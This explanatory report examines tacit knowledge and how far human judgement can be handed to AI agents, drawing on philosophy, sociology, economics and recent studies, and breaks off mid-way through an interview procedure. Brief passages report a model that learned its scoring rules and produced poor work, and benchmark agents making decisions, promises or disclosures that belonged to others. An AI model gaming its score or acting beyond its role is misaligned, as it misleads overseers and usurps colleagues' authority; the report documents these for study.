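# Tacit knowledge and the limits of automating human judgement in AI-assisted work

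## What tacit knowledge is and why it matters when work is handed to AI

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses in judging or acting but has not put into words, or cannot. A hospital ward manager uses it to see that a rota will cause trouble among the staff even though it breaks no rule. A programmer uses it when remembering that one part of a company's software depends on another in a way that no document mentions. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge that people have put into words, rules, formulas or code that others can use. Anyone who hands work to an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to decide which judgements the system can make with the material it has, and which still need a person who knows things that the material leaves out.

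### A programming job with two unwritten rules

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, describe a small programming task for which the written instructions were not enough. They gave it to a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs commands over many steps with little supervision. The agent had to write one function that sets up a question-answering engine. Such an engine searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. The agent had the task description, the project's entire code, the source of every component the function depends on, and a summary of what it had learned about them by exploring the project. Its code ran without error but failed every test.

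The failure happened because the agent broke two of the project's conventions. To find relevant passages, the engine converts the question and the stored passages into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. This project wraps each question in a fixed template before converting it, so the passages need the same template for their numbers to be comparable. The agent converted the passages without it. Several parts of the project also look up the language model in a shared directory while they run, so whoever sets up the engine must register the model there as well as pass it to the engine directly. The agent skipped the registration, and without it those parts fall back on a default model and give wrong results without warning. Developers learn such conventions by working on a project for a long time, and nobody had written these two down.

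Giving the agent more to read helped little. On a wider set of such tasks the agent, which ran on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19.1% at the first attempt. Supplying the source code of every relevant component raised the score by about a fifth in relative terms, and supplying the agent's own summaries as well brought a relative gain of only 4.8%. Stronger models have since overtaken this one, so the pattern matters more than the scores. For the question-answering engine, the agent's record of its reasoning contains no search for either convention and no sign of doubt. Jiang and colleagues believe that, in general, a worker who lacks tacit knowledge has no cue to look for it.

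Yet each convention takes only a sentence or two to state once somebody has noticed it, so the developers could have written both down. Other tacit knowledge may be impossible to write down, and much of the difficulty in dividing work between people and AI is telling the two kinds apart.

### Judgement, missing facts and oversight

A judgement is a decision about a particular case that the available rules do not settle. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) gives the example of a company that tells its customer service staff to empathise with upset customers before discussing a solution. One customer wants to know the refund amount, and repeated empathy makes matters worse. Experienced staff may remember a similar customer and state the amount straight away. The company wrote down the rule but left staff to share the exception through anecdotes, so a model has to infer where the rule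 stops applying. If it gets this wrong, people may blame a lack of common sense, although nobody supplied the exception.

Sometimes the person has no special skill, only private information, meaning facts about a case that the model lacks. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that shares three workplace files at a user's request. Whether it should have shared them depends on who the recipient is, what each document is for and where it came from, none of which the assistant can see. A careful employee with the same restricted view could easily make the same mistake. The remedy in such cases is to give the system the facts, which is usually much easier than teaching it a skill.

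In practice, planners' knowledge mixes what can be written down with what is harder to record. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype tested with 16 nurses and shift planners. The program forecasts a ward's care needs and staff absences over the next 30 days, then proposes changes to single shifts that reduce over- and understaffing and breaches of rules such as the limit of five working days in a row. The participants treated its proposals as a starting point. One said a human should take another look because colleagues have many wishes. Another suggested entering personal data as further rules, which would turn some of what planners keep in their heads into ordinary data. It is harder to enter how a planner weighs one nurse's wish against another's, and against who gave way last time.

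In the same study, participants who felt more confident in their decisions accepted fewer of the program's proposals, but confidence was not reliably related to performance in the forecasting tasks. When a planner rejects a proposal, it therefore takes a separate test to find out whether the planner or the program was right.

Human oversight is any arrangement by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. A human in the loop is a person who must act, usually by approving, before the system's output takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" more broadly, to include people who give feedback or label data, and traces the term to three fields. In aviation, the person in the loop prevents unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises a consequential act, and in machine learning,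 the person's responses are used for further training. Someone who uses an AI agent at work may now fill all three roles while also trying to get a job done.

Neither term implies that the person knows anything the model doesn't. A company can require a signature from an employee who has no relevant tacit knowledge. Even an employee who has it may approve a wrong output, because reviewers often miss errors.

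### How a model acquires a judgement

A model can learn to make a judgement from instructions, examples of past decisions, or feedback on its own attempts. Each requires people to put something different into words.

Instructions are text that the model reads before or during the work, and they don't change its internal parameters. This route requires the most from people, who must state the rule and its exceptions, although modern models have enough general knowledge that people need to write down only what is specific to their workplace. It is also the cheapest route. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 20 builders and a survey of 80 more, found that builders of coding agents commonly try it first. Teams write recurring pitfalls, old constraints and project conventions into files called skills, and 83.8% of survey respondents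 rated the practice effective. Instructions can't convey what nobody thought to write down. One interviewee described asking a colleague why a piece of code looked the way it did, and added that "the model has no way to ask".

Examples require less of people because nobody has to explain a decision. People supply past cases, each with the decision that somebody made. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded decision more probable given the facts of the case, and after enough cases the model produces similar decisions for new ones. (A few examples placed in the instructions can have a similar effect without any training.) But people must have recorded both the decisions and the facts they depended on. If a planner refuses a shift swap because two nurses work badly together, and the record holds only names and dates, the refusal is noise in the training data. Training on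 past decisions also reproduces the mistakes and prejudices in them.

Feedback works on the model's own attempts. The model tries a task, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. What people must state depends on where the score comes from:

- A verifier is a program that checks mechanically whether an output meets a condition. People must state the condition exactly enough for a computer to test it, but they need not know how to meet it.
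- A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a person or a model scores a piece of work. The criteria must be in words, though the words can be as loose as "clear" or "proportionate", which leaves part of the judgement to whoever does the scoring.
- Human preferences come from people who compare outputs and pick the better one. They need to state no criterion at all. They do have to recognise good work when they see it, and to agree often enough for the model to find a pattern.

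The score can diverge from what people want. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 builders, and 18 lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good. Some used existing tests as the standard just because they existed, even where those tests rejected a better solution. One described a model that scored highly but produced terrible results because it had learned the scoring rules. Another said that "taste" separates an outstanding senior developer from a strong graduate, because the senior developer knows where to make a change and what kind of change would be good. This interviewee could not say how to define or measure taste. Collecting preferences seems a natural way to capture it, since that requires no definition, but it takes up the time of the few people who have taste.

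Jiang and colleagues combined the routes to recover conventions like those in the question-answering engine. They removed the bodies of functions that developers had already written and had the agent write them again. They then ran both versions on the same inputs and returned every difference to the agent, which revised its code until no differences remained or it reached a limit on the number of rounds. The agent also wrote short notes on what it had got wrong. The system attaches each note to the code it concerns and displays it whenever a later task touches that code. The success rate was 16.7% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method's. The developers did not have to explain anything, because their existing code served as the verifier, and rules that had been tacit ended up as written notes. The method needs a trusted original and a mechanical way to compare results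 with it. A hospital ward has old rotas but lacks the mechanical comparison, because no program can determine which of two rotas the staff found fair.

### From Polanyi to machine learning

The idea that people have skills they cannot fully explain is much older than these methods. The Hungarian-British philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a familiar face among a huge number of others but cannot explain how.

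The remark became a practical problem for the builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system was a program that imitated a specialist, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, by applying a large set of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described the work of the "knowledge engineer", who acquired specialists' knowledge, represented it in a program and used it to construct and explain lines of reasoning. Acquiring the knowledge turned out to be the bottleneck, because specialists could settle the case in front of them but often could not give the rule they had followed, or gave one that failed on the next case. The programs had only the rules they were given and no general knowledge to fill the gaps, so whatever the specialist left out was missing.

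In 2014 the economist David Autor named the problem "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain which jobs computers had left alone. Computers had replaced people in routine tasks that a programmer could spell out, many of them in middle-income clerical and production work. They had made much less headway with abstract and manual tasks. Abstract tasks, common in professional and managerial jobs, call for problem-solving, intuition, creativity or persuasion. Manual tasks, such as cleaning, call for adapting to a situation, recognising objects or dealing with people face to face. In Autor's account, tacit knowledge protected both kinds of work, so employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrank in the middle.

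That protection depended on programmers having to write the rules. Machine learning removed the requirement, because a system could learn patterns from examples without anyone describing them. Strong players of the board game Go rely heavily on intuition, yet in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The writer Nicholas Carr had already argued in *The Glass Cage* (2014) that a machine can reach the same results as people without following the same rules. Autor (2022) reviewed the effects of technology on work again, in a paper whose subtitle runs from "unbridled enthusiasm" to "vast uncertainty". A judgement is no longer safe from automation just because it is tacit. Whether a model can take it over depends on whether suitable examples or feedback exist, and people have to find that out case by case.

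### AI agents at work in late 2026

As of late 2026, AI agents write and test software, answer messages, handle documents and carry out multi-step office tasks, often asking a person only for occasional approval. The AI company Anthropic reports that by May 2026 the agent Claude Code was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software.

AI agents do less well on what is specific to an organisation. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated company by running many checks on their work. Agents passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical and 69.7% of those whose difficulty came from the organisation. Their weakest area was discretion and fairness, where they passed 61.3% of the organisational checks. Typical failures were making decisions, making promises or sharing information when that was someone else's job. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026)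 reports a similar failure in a real team, where an agent treated an executive as a front-line responder.

*CoworkerBench* also had professionals do the agents' work, most of them with an AI assistant. The average agent beat them by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21 on organisational checks other than discretion, while the two were about level on discretion and fairness. The comparison favoured the agents, since the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed. Even so, it suggests that the knowledge needed for organisational judgement comes from time spent in a particular organisation, and that a person without that time may have little to add. The results do not show how agents compare with long-serving staff.

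### The questions to answer, in order

Someone dividing work between people and AI therefore has to answer several questions, and the order matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

1. Why has nobody put this judgement into words? Perhaps nobody took the trouble, perhaps the skill is a bodily one, or perhaps it lives in the shared practice of a community. (The sociologist Harry Collins calls these relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.) If the first reason is the true one, writing the rule down may settle the matter.
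2. How much of the judgement can people state, and how much can a model learn from examples? A planner may be able to list every colleague's wishes and still be unable to say how to weigh them.
3. Does the person know something that the model does not? If not, that person's approval may still serve accountability, but it brings no extra knowledge to the decision.
4. How should the person review the model's work, and how can the organisation check that the review catches errors? Knowledge that a reviewer has but does not use protects nobody.
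5. How will people keep the ability to judge once the model does most of the work? Those who learned the job by doing it will eventually leave, and their successors may never have done it unaided.
6. What evidence would justify ending the human role? An agent that misses a project's unwritten conventions today may follow them after some practice, so it helps to decide in advance which results would be good enough.

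## Why some judgements resist being written down

A ward manager who can see that a rota will cause trouble may never have stated a rule for spotting it, either because nobody has asked for one or because the manager is responding to signs that no questioning would bring out. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have proposed several such explanations. Most imply that machines will be unable to do certain things, and some of those predictions have failed.

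### Applying a rule takes skill

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that rules can never be the whole of a skill, because it takes skill to apply them. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick of the game. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it. If he does think of it, he may not see that it fits the position, or how to follow it there.

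One could give a player a further rule about when to use each maxim. But he could apply that rule well or badly too, so he would need another rule for applying it, and so on without end. At some point he must be able to act well without consulting a rule. Ryle accepted that good players observe principles, in the sense that their play conforms to them. Other people extract the principles afterwards, as cookery writers extract recipes from what cooks already do, and the results are useful mainly to learners. People learn the skill itself through exercises, guided by a teacher's criticism and examples.

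Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), raised a related problem about what a rule requires. A teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. His answers up to 1,000 fit both "add two" and "add two up to 1,000 and four after that". The teacher can explain what "add two" means, but the pupil can misread the explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do from case to case. They acquire it through training by others who already share the practice.

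The same thing happens with the company rule about empathising with upset customers. Managers can add an exception for customers who just want the refund amount, but staff must then recognise these customers, and any definition of them would also need interpreting.

Neither argument shows that machines can't follow rules. A computer carries out an instruction in its code without consulting another instruction, because engineers built its circuits to do so. This works as long as the instruction leaves nothing to interpret. Expert systems ran into trouble because specialists' rules usually need interpretation. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, lists the ability to understand legitimate rule-breaking among the things these programs lacked.

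Language models have largely acquired what Ryle's bad chess player lacked. They can apply a loosely worded instruction to a case its writer never considered, and they learned to do so from a vast number of examples and from correction of their own attempts, much as Ryle describes people learning. Wittgenstein's problem remains, because any set of examples fits more than one rule. A model's judgements can match the staff's on every case they have tried and still differ on the next one, so a test made up of familiar cases gives limited assurance.

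### Whether skill is knowledge of facts

The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reject Ryle's distinction in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. By their definition, which Bzdak quotes in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (2008), Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows to be a way for her to ride, and she thinks of this fact "under a practical mode of presentation", roughly in the form in which it guides action.

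They reply to the regress that people can use a fact without first performing an act that itself takes skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a driver who knows that the light ahead is red and brakes without deliberately contemplating the fact. Someone leaving a room likewise turns the knob and pushes without thinking about how doors open. Ryle's defenders answer that even things people do without intending to can be intelligent, such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing. If using a fact can be intelligent or stupid in this way, the difference still needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* applies the same objection to the practical mode of presentation, since a person would have to think of the fact under the correct mode.

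A second dispute concerns a non-swimmer whose instructor points to someone in the water and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner now knows a fact about how to swim but still cannot swim. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's view reply that the learner does not yet know the fact in the practical form. Critics find that notion obscure, or suspect that it is just skill under another name. One attempt to clarify it compares it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the system can already carry out. Bzdak objects by citing an amnesic patient who learned new skills but could not learn new facts.

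This dispute has only a limited bearing on how to divide work between people and AI. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that a skill consists of knowing a fact, people may be able to convey that fact only by pointing to it ("this is how you do it"), which isn't possible in a written manual. But their argument does mean that nobody should call a judgement unwritable just because it is a matter of know-how.

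### Attending from clues to a whole

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) uses attention to explain why skilled people so often fail to produce rules for what they do. He distinguishes what a person attends to from the clues they rely on in doing so. Someone exploring a dark room with a stick at first notices jerks against the palm. With practice, they feel the far end of the stick touching things and stop noticing the jerks. In Polanyi's terms, they attend from the jerks to the objects in the room. A doctor looking at a lung X-ray attends from patches of light and dark to a disease, after struggling for weeks as a student to see anything in the picture.

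Experts cannot state the rule behind such a judgement because the clues they rely on help only while their attention is elsewhere. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring the performance to a halt. Some clues never reach awareness at all. Polanyi cites a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not say which syllables they were. In his earlier essay *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi adds that they named the wrong ones when questioned. Experts who explain their decisions may also be giving the wrong reasons in good faith.

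Even people who teach these judgements cannot put them fully into words. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students have to learn at the bedside what those symptoms look like in a patient. The teacher can only point to cases, and the student has to work out the rest from them.

Polanyi did not claim that the clues are beyond discovery. He allowed that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that people could observe the shock syllables perfectly well once somebody had identified them. What he denied was that a list of clues could replace the skill. A cyclist stays upright by steering towards the side on which the bicycle is tipping, along a curve of radius *r* that depends on the speed *v* and the angle of imbalance *a*:

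*r* ∝ *v*² / *a*

A cyclist keeps their balance by steering in a curve, which should be gentler the faster the bicycle is moving and tighter the more it tips. The formula for this is short, but nobody learns to ride by memorising it.

If Polanyi was right, programs built by asking experts for their rules should do badly at recognising things, and they did. Programs that learn from examples avoid this problem. Phones now recognise their owners' faces, and software trained on labelled X-rays finds signs of lung disease. Polanyi also held that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because people must understand and apply any statement tacitly. The success of such software does not test this claim, which is about human understanding.

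A model can learn a judgement from examples only if they contain the clues people use to make it. Polanyi tells how Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. A model trained on the photographs would have lacked the clue that let Fuchs identify him. A model trained on patients' charts likewise lacks the clues it needs when nurses judge by how a patient looks.

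### Expertise as response to a situation

Polanyi still allowed that principles lie behind a skill, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that experts have mostly stopped using rules. In their account, learners begin with rules and pass through several stages as they gain experience, until in familiar situations they do "what normally works" without deliberating. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) illustrates this with two nurses. The novice works through a checklist of vital signs and medication times, while the experienced nurse notices a shift in a patient's breathing, colour or mood and adjusts the care, often before the monitors register any change. When pressed for the rule, experts tend to go back to what they were taught as beginners, which is no longer what they do.

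Other researchers think this leaves out too much of the expert's thinking. Fernand Gobet, who studies expertise, argues that experts store many discrete patterns, which let them recognise a position quickly and guide a selective search of what might happen next. The philosophers John McDowell and Barbara Montero hold that conceptual or conscious thought is involved in much more of expert action than the Dreyfuses allowed. Rousse and Scapini reply that the Dreyfus model has room for deliberation, since experts step back and think when a situation is unfamiliar or when they want to improve. If Gobet is right, a patient interviewer can learn a good deal from an expert, because there are patterns and lines of analysis to find.

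Hubert Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster at chess. Collins explains that this seemed reasonable because grandmasters appeared to take in the board as a whole, while a program could only follow a tree of moves and replies, which soon grows too large for any computer. But faster chips let programs look slightly further ahead, and this, together with a way of estimating the strength of a position, was enough to beat anyone without calculating close to the end of the game. Later programs played millions of games against themselves and learned which moves eventually led to victory.

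Dreyfus may have been right about how grandmasters see the board, but he overlooked that a machine can reach the same result in a different way, as Carr later pointed out. Chess is well suited to machines because its rules are complete and the result of a game is always clear. A nurse who changes a patient's care, by contrast, may never find out whether the change helped.

### Laboratories, bodies and communities

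Collins, who studies how scientists pass on what they know, classifies tacit knowledge by why it stays tacit. His first evidence came from laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, then a new kind of gas laser. In 1974 he reported that no laboratory had built one from published papers alone. The successful groups had all been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a detail that the documents left out. A lead connects the laser's top electrode to a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand this heavy capacitor on the bench, but the laser would not work because the lead would be too long. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning that it opposes the sudden rush of current the laser needs. Groups with a working laser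 kept the lead short by hanging the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. Visitors could copy this arrangement without knowing why it mattered, and researchers described the difference in terms of inductance only later.

Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. It stays unstated because of who has talked to whom and what they thought worth mentioning, or because nobody has yet noticed that it matters. The two conventions that caused the coding agent to fail were of this kind. People can put any given piece of it into words, but new work keeps producing more, so an organisation never finishes recording it.

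Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Collins argues that the physics of cycling can be stated in full, but that people calculate too slowly to use it before they fall off. On this view, the obstacle is a human limit that machines need not share. Self-balancing scooters, for example, stay upright by calculation.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals acquire it by taking part. A cyclist in traffic needs it to understand what a driver's hesitation means, which differs between countries. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor arguing that the standard type of detector could not work. One reader called it professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to pursue it, knowing that they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein. Some had never heard of the journal or the author,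 and some noticed that the journal's authors mostly cited one another. Others found the argument typical of a campaign against relativity that physicists had long since dismissed. A program could count how often authors cite their own circle, but somebody would have to decide how much is too much, and Collins and Thorne admit that their own paper cites Collins a great deal. The physicists had learned to make such decisions during their training, largely through conversation.

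### What Collins makes of language models

Collins considers neural networks a large advance on hand-written rules. The old programs were limited to a fixed set of rules extracted from experts, while a network finds patterns that human cultures have put into their own texts, and can keep up as the culture changes. But he thinks training on the internet differs from growing up in a society. A child starts in a small, trusting group, where things have stable names and people are expected to tell the truth, and only later meets the full range of opinion. A language model starts with the full range, and its developers correct it afterwards by having people rank its answers. Collins and Thorne add that new knowledge in a science exists at first mainly as talk within a small group, which models have no access to. Models also miss much workplace knowledge, because people pass it on in conversation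 at shift handovers and in corridors.

To test their view, Collins and Thorne altered the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant hoping to win a car chooses one of three boxes, one with the car and two with goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. The contestant should accept, because the first box holds the car only one time in three, so the remaining box holds it two times in three. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse and put it to 20 language models in April 2025. All 20 advised switching, and none considered that survivors might want the goat. All ten people in the final human sample did consider it, and several concluded that the contestant should keep the first box, which probably holds a goat to milk or eat.

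The contrast is striking, but the comparison was not quite even. Collins and Thorne had 14 human replies and discarded four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. The unexplained answers were a plain yes and a plain no, and either could have come from someone who never thought about goats. The models are also more than a year and a half old.

Collins and Thorne expect models to pass once people have discussed the puzzle in print. Something similar happened with an earlier variant that had glass doors, which ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 and later got right. They take this as evidence that models seem cleverer mainly because people have written more down, although they accept that better architecture and training help too. This explanation is hard to test because a model that passes may be repeating a published answer, and only a new puzzle can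 rule that out. It also doesn't account for the chess programs Collins describes, which surpassed human play without drawing on anyone's opinion. Models can go beyond what people have written when a game or a verifier supplies the feedback, but when a community's opinion determines the right answer, as with the fringe paper, they depend on what members have recorded or are willing to share.

A later classification, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to their sources of information. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, Davies's definition is that a system tacitly knows a rule if a single state inside it causes all the behaviour that fits the rule. This definition doesn't require membership of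 a community, so Budding and Collins can both be right. But people who say that a task must stay with a human because it needs tacit knowledge have to say which sense they mean.

### Local facts and the cost of writing things down

Some knowledge stays unwritten even though anyone who has it could state it in a sentence. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), an essay against central economic planning, Friedrich Hayek called it knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. Such facts are scattered among many people and soon go out of date. Statistics leave them out because the people compiling the figures have to group together things that differ in place or quality. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make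 the decisions, using prices to learn what people elsewhere need.

Hayek's argument implies that a central machine would lack these facts however well it reasoned. This has held up only in part. Ride-hailing companies can assign drivers to passengers centrally because every phone continuously reports its position. But no device reports that two nurses quarrelled yesterday, so a central system lacks that information until somebody enters it.

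In "The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness" (2000), the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that most of what people call tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, because doing so would cost more than anyone expects to gain. The costs include developing a vocabulary, writing the text, teaching people to use it and keeping it up to date. The benefits grow with the number of users and with how long the knowledge stays true. A single ward gains little from a manual on its own rota, but a group of 300 similar hospitals might gain a lot from a shared one.

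They also warned observers about the "displaced codebook", a textbook or standard that a group's members absorbed so long ago that they never open or mention it. A visitor who sees them working skilfully without consulting written rules may conclude that their knowledge is tacit, even though it is written down.

This critique has merit, and it fits both the laser and the coding conventions. AI makes writing knowledge down less work, because a model can interview staff and draft the notes, and more useful, because a single note can guide every agent in the company. Some knowledge that people sensibly left unwritten a few years ago is probably worth writing down now. The critique explains the swimmer and the doctor with the X-ray less well, because a learner would still have to practise however much was spent on describing the skill.

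### Working out what outcomes are worth

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use "judgement" in a narrower sense than this report does. In "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity" (2018) and related work, it means working out what the possible outcomes of a decision are worth. Machine learning provides predictions of how likely each outcome is, and a decision needs both. One of their examples is a card company that must approve or decline a payment that may be fraudulent. A simplified version, with invented figures, shows how such a decision can pass to a machine:

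1. The model examines the payment and estimates the probability of fraud, *p*.
2. Somebody works out what each mistake would cost. Approving a fraudulent payment costs *F*, here £200. Declining a genuine one annoys a customer, who may leave, and costs *D*, here £50. This step is the judgement.
3. The expected cost of approving is *p* × *F*, and the expected cost of declining is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Declining is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *F*), which is 50/250, or 0.2.
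4. From then on a program can compare each new *p* with 0.2 and act, and no person has anything left to decide when a payment comes in.

The values matter as much as the prediction. If the customer is travelling abroad and would be stranded without the card, the company may put *D* at £200, which raises the threshold to 0.5. The company would then approve a payment with a 30% chance of fraud, which it would decline for the first customer. The automated decision still depends on human judgement, which someone exercised once, in advance, for every payment of that kind.

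The machine can't take over when it is too much work to value the outcomes of every possible situation in advance. Ten yes-or-no features of a situation give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Most will never occur, so it is less work to wait until one does and have a person judge it then. Lawyers leave remote possibilities out of contracts for the same reason. Better prediction can make judgement more valuable in this model. Someone who can't tell what will happen always takes the safe option and has no need to value the alternatives, but a good forecast makes it worth working out what each of them would bring.

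Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recognised that a machine might learn to predict people's judgements by observing enough of their choices. Language models have made judgement easier still to automate, because they can suggest a plausible value for a situation that nobody listed. But people's choices often depart measurably from the criteria they state, so it may be unclear whether the machine should follow the choices or the criteria. Sometimes there is also no value to discover until somebody with the authority decides on one. When two nurses both want Christmas off, a model can predict whom the manager would choose, but the nurses may still want the manager to make the choice and answer for it.

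### Could a full explanation have been an expert system?

Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that a language model's valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture. Cheng reasons that if someone could fully explain a model, a set of human-readable rules would describe what it does with every input, and those rules would amount to an expert system. But decades of experience have, in Cheng's view, shown expert systems to be weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist.

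The argument's weak point is its appeal to experience. The history of expert systems covers only the rules that people managed to write by interviewing specialists, so other rules might exist. A language model is a program, and its parameters and the arithmetic performed on them are a complete set of instructions that someone could print. If that printout counts as "human-readable", then a human-readable set of rules exists that does everything the model does. If the term covers only what a person could take in, the argument shows that the full description is too long for people to grasp, which few would dispute.

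Cheng anticipates this reply and argues that the obstacle is the structure of the rules, not their length. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment ago. Cheng holds that separate if-then rules can't represent quantities that continuously affect one another, and therefore rejects Collins's view that cyclists simply can't calculate fast enough. If-then rules are indeed a poor format for such a skill, but equations handle it much better, as the cycling formula does for three quantities that vary together. Language models also run on digital computers, which store every parameter as a finite string of digits and work in separate steps. If continuity made a skill impossible to describe in discrete terms,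 such a computer could not have that skill either.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Even if no set of rules covers everything a model can do, the abilities that rules do cover may still be valuable. Companies pay for models that apply written conventions correctly, and the coding agent in the first section became more useful after its system turned unwritten conventions into notes. If Budding is right that a single internal state can underlie rule-following behaviour, researchers who find such a state may be able to state more such rules. Cheng accepts that partial explanations have scientific and safety value.

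Where specialists could state their rules well, ordinary software could often already do the job. If a model clearly outperforms an organisation's old rule-based program, the improvement probably comes from things that nobody had stated. Organisations therefore have reason not to demand a complete set of rules before giving a model any work. However, being hard to explain does not make a judgement trustworthy, since prejudices and bad habits can be just as hard to put into words.

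### Reasons for being unstated, and what each would take

A judgement can be unstated for several of these reasons at once. A rota, for example, depends on facts about this week, signs the manager could not list and a view of whose turn it is to give way. It helps to separate these parts before looking for a remedy in the table.

| Why it is unstated | Can people state it? | Can a model learn it from examples? | What that would take |
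|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed it, or writing it down was not worth the cost | Yes, often in a sentence or two | Yes, if past work shows it consistently | Someone who compares good work with failed work, and notes that people keep up to date |
| It consists of local facts that soon change | Yes, while they are true | No, because past cases don't contain today's facts | Live access to the facts, or a decision by the person who has them |
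| The rule exists, but applying it takes skill | The rule can be stated, its application only in part | Largely, though a model may go its own way on new kinds of case | Many attempts with corrections, and tests on unfamiliar cases |
| The person relies on clues without being able to name them | In part, and outside observers may find more than the person can | Yes, if the records contain the clues | Many cases with reliable answers, recorded with the same signals that the person used |
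| The skill is in the body | The physics can be stated, but this hardly helps a human learner | Yes, through demonstrations and trial and error | Sensors, a machine body or a good simulator, and a clear measure of success |
| It belongs to a community's shared and changing practice | Only as a snapshot | In part, as far as the practice leaves a record | Access to conversations as well as documents, and continuing correction by members |
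| Nobody has settled what the outcomes are worth | Yes, once someone with authority decides, unless there are too many situations to value in advance | Past choices can be predicted, but they do not show that the choices were right | Values set in advance for common cases, and a person to decide the rest |

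## Getting unstated knowledge out of experts and into a model

Experts can usually say more about one case than about their work in general. A ward manager who has no rule for spotting a bad rota may still remember exactly what was wrong with last month's. Since the late 1970s, researchers have used this to draw out knowledge that people had never put into words, through a family of interview methods called cognitive task analysis. A language model can now also conduct the interviews, or infer an expert's method from records of the expert's work.

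### Interviewing experts about hard cases

The critical decision method is the most established of these techniques, and *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes it in detail. An interviewer spends up to two hours on one difficult incident that the expert handled. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the method with 19 neonatal intensive care nurses to find out how they recognise necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of the bowel. Babies survive more often if someone notices it early, but each early sign can also have a harmless cause.

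The procedure, with details from the nurses' interviews, runs as follows:

1. Choose hard cases from the past, including failures. The interviewers asked each nurse for a case in which the nurse had rightly suspected the disease, then for one in which the suspicion had been wrong and one in which the nurse had missed or misread the early signs.
2. Have the expert tell the story of the case, and draw a timeline that marks every point at which their view of the situation changed. The nurses' view changed 3.8 times per case on average.
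3. Return to each of those points. Ask what the expert noticed, what they took it to mean, what they did or decided against doing, and where a beginner would have gone wrong.
4. Compare the answers across cases and experts, and write down the signs and steps that recur.
5. Try the written version on cases that played no part in the interviews.

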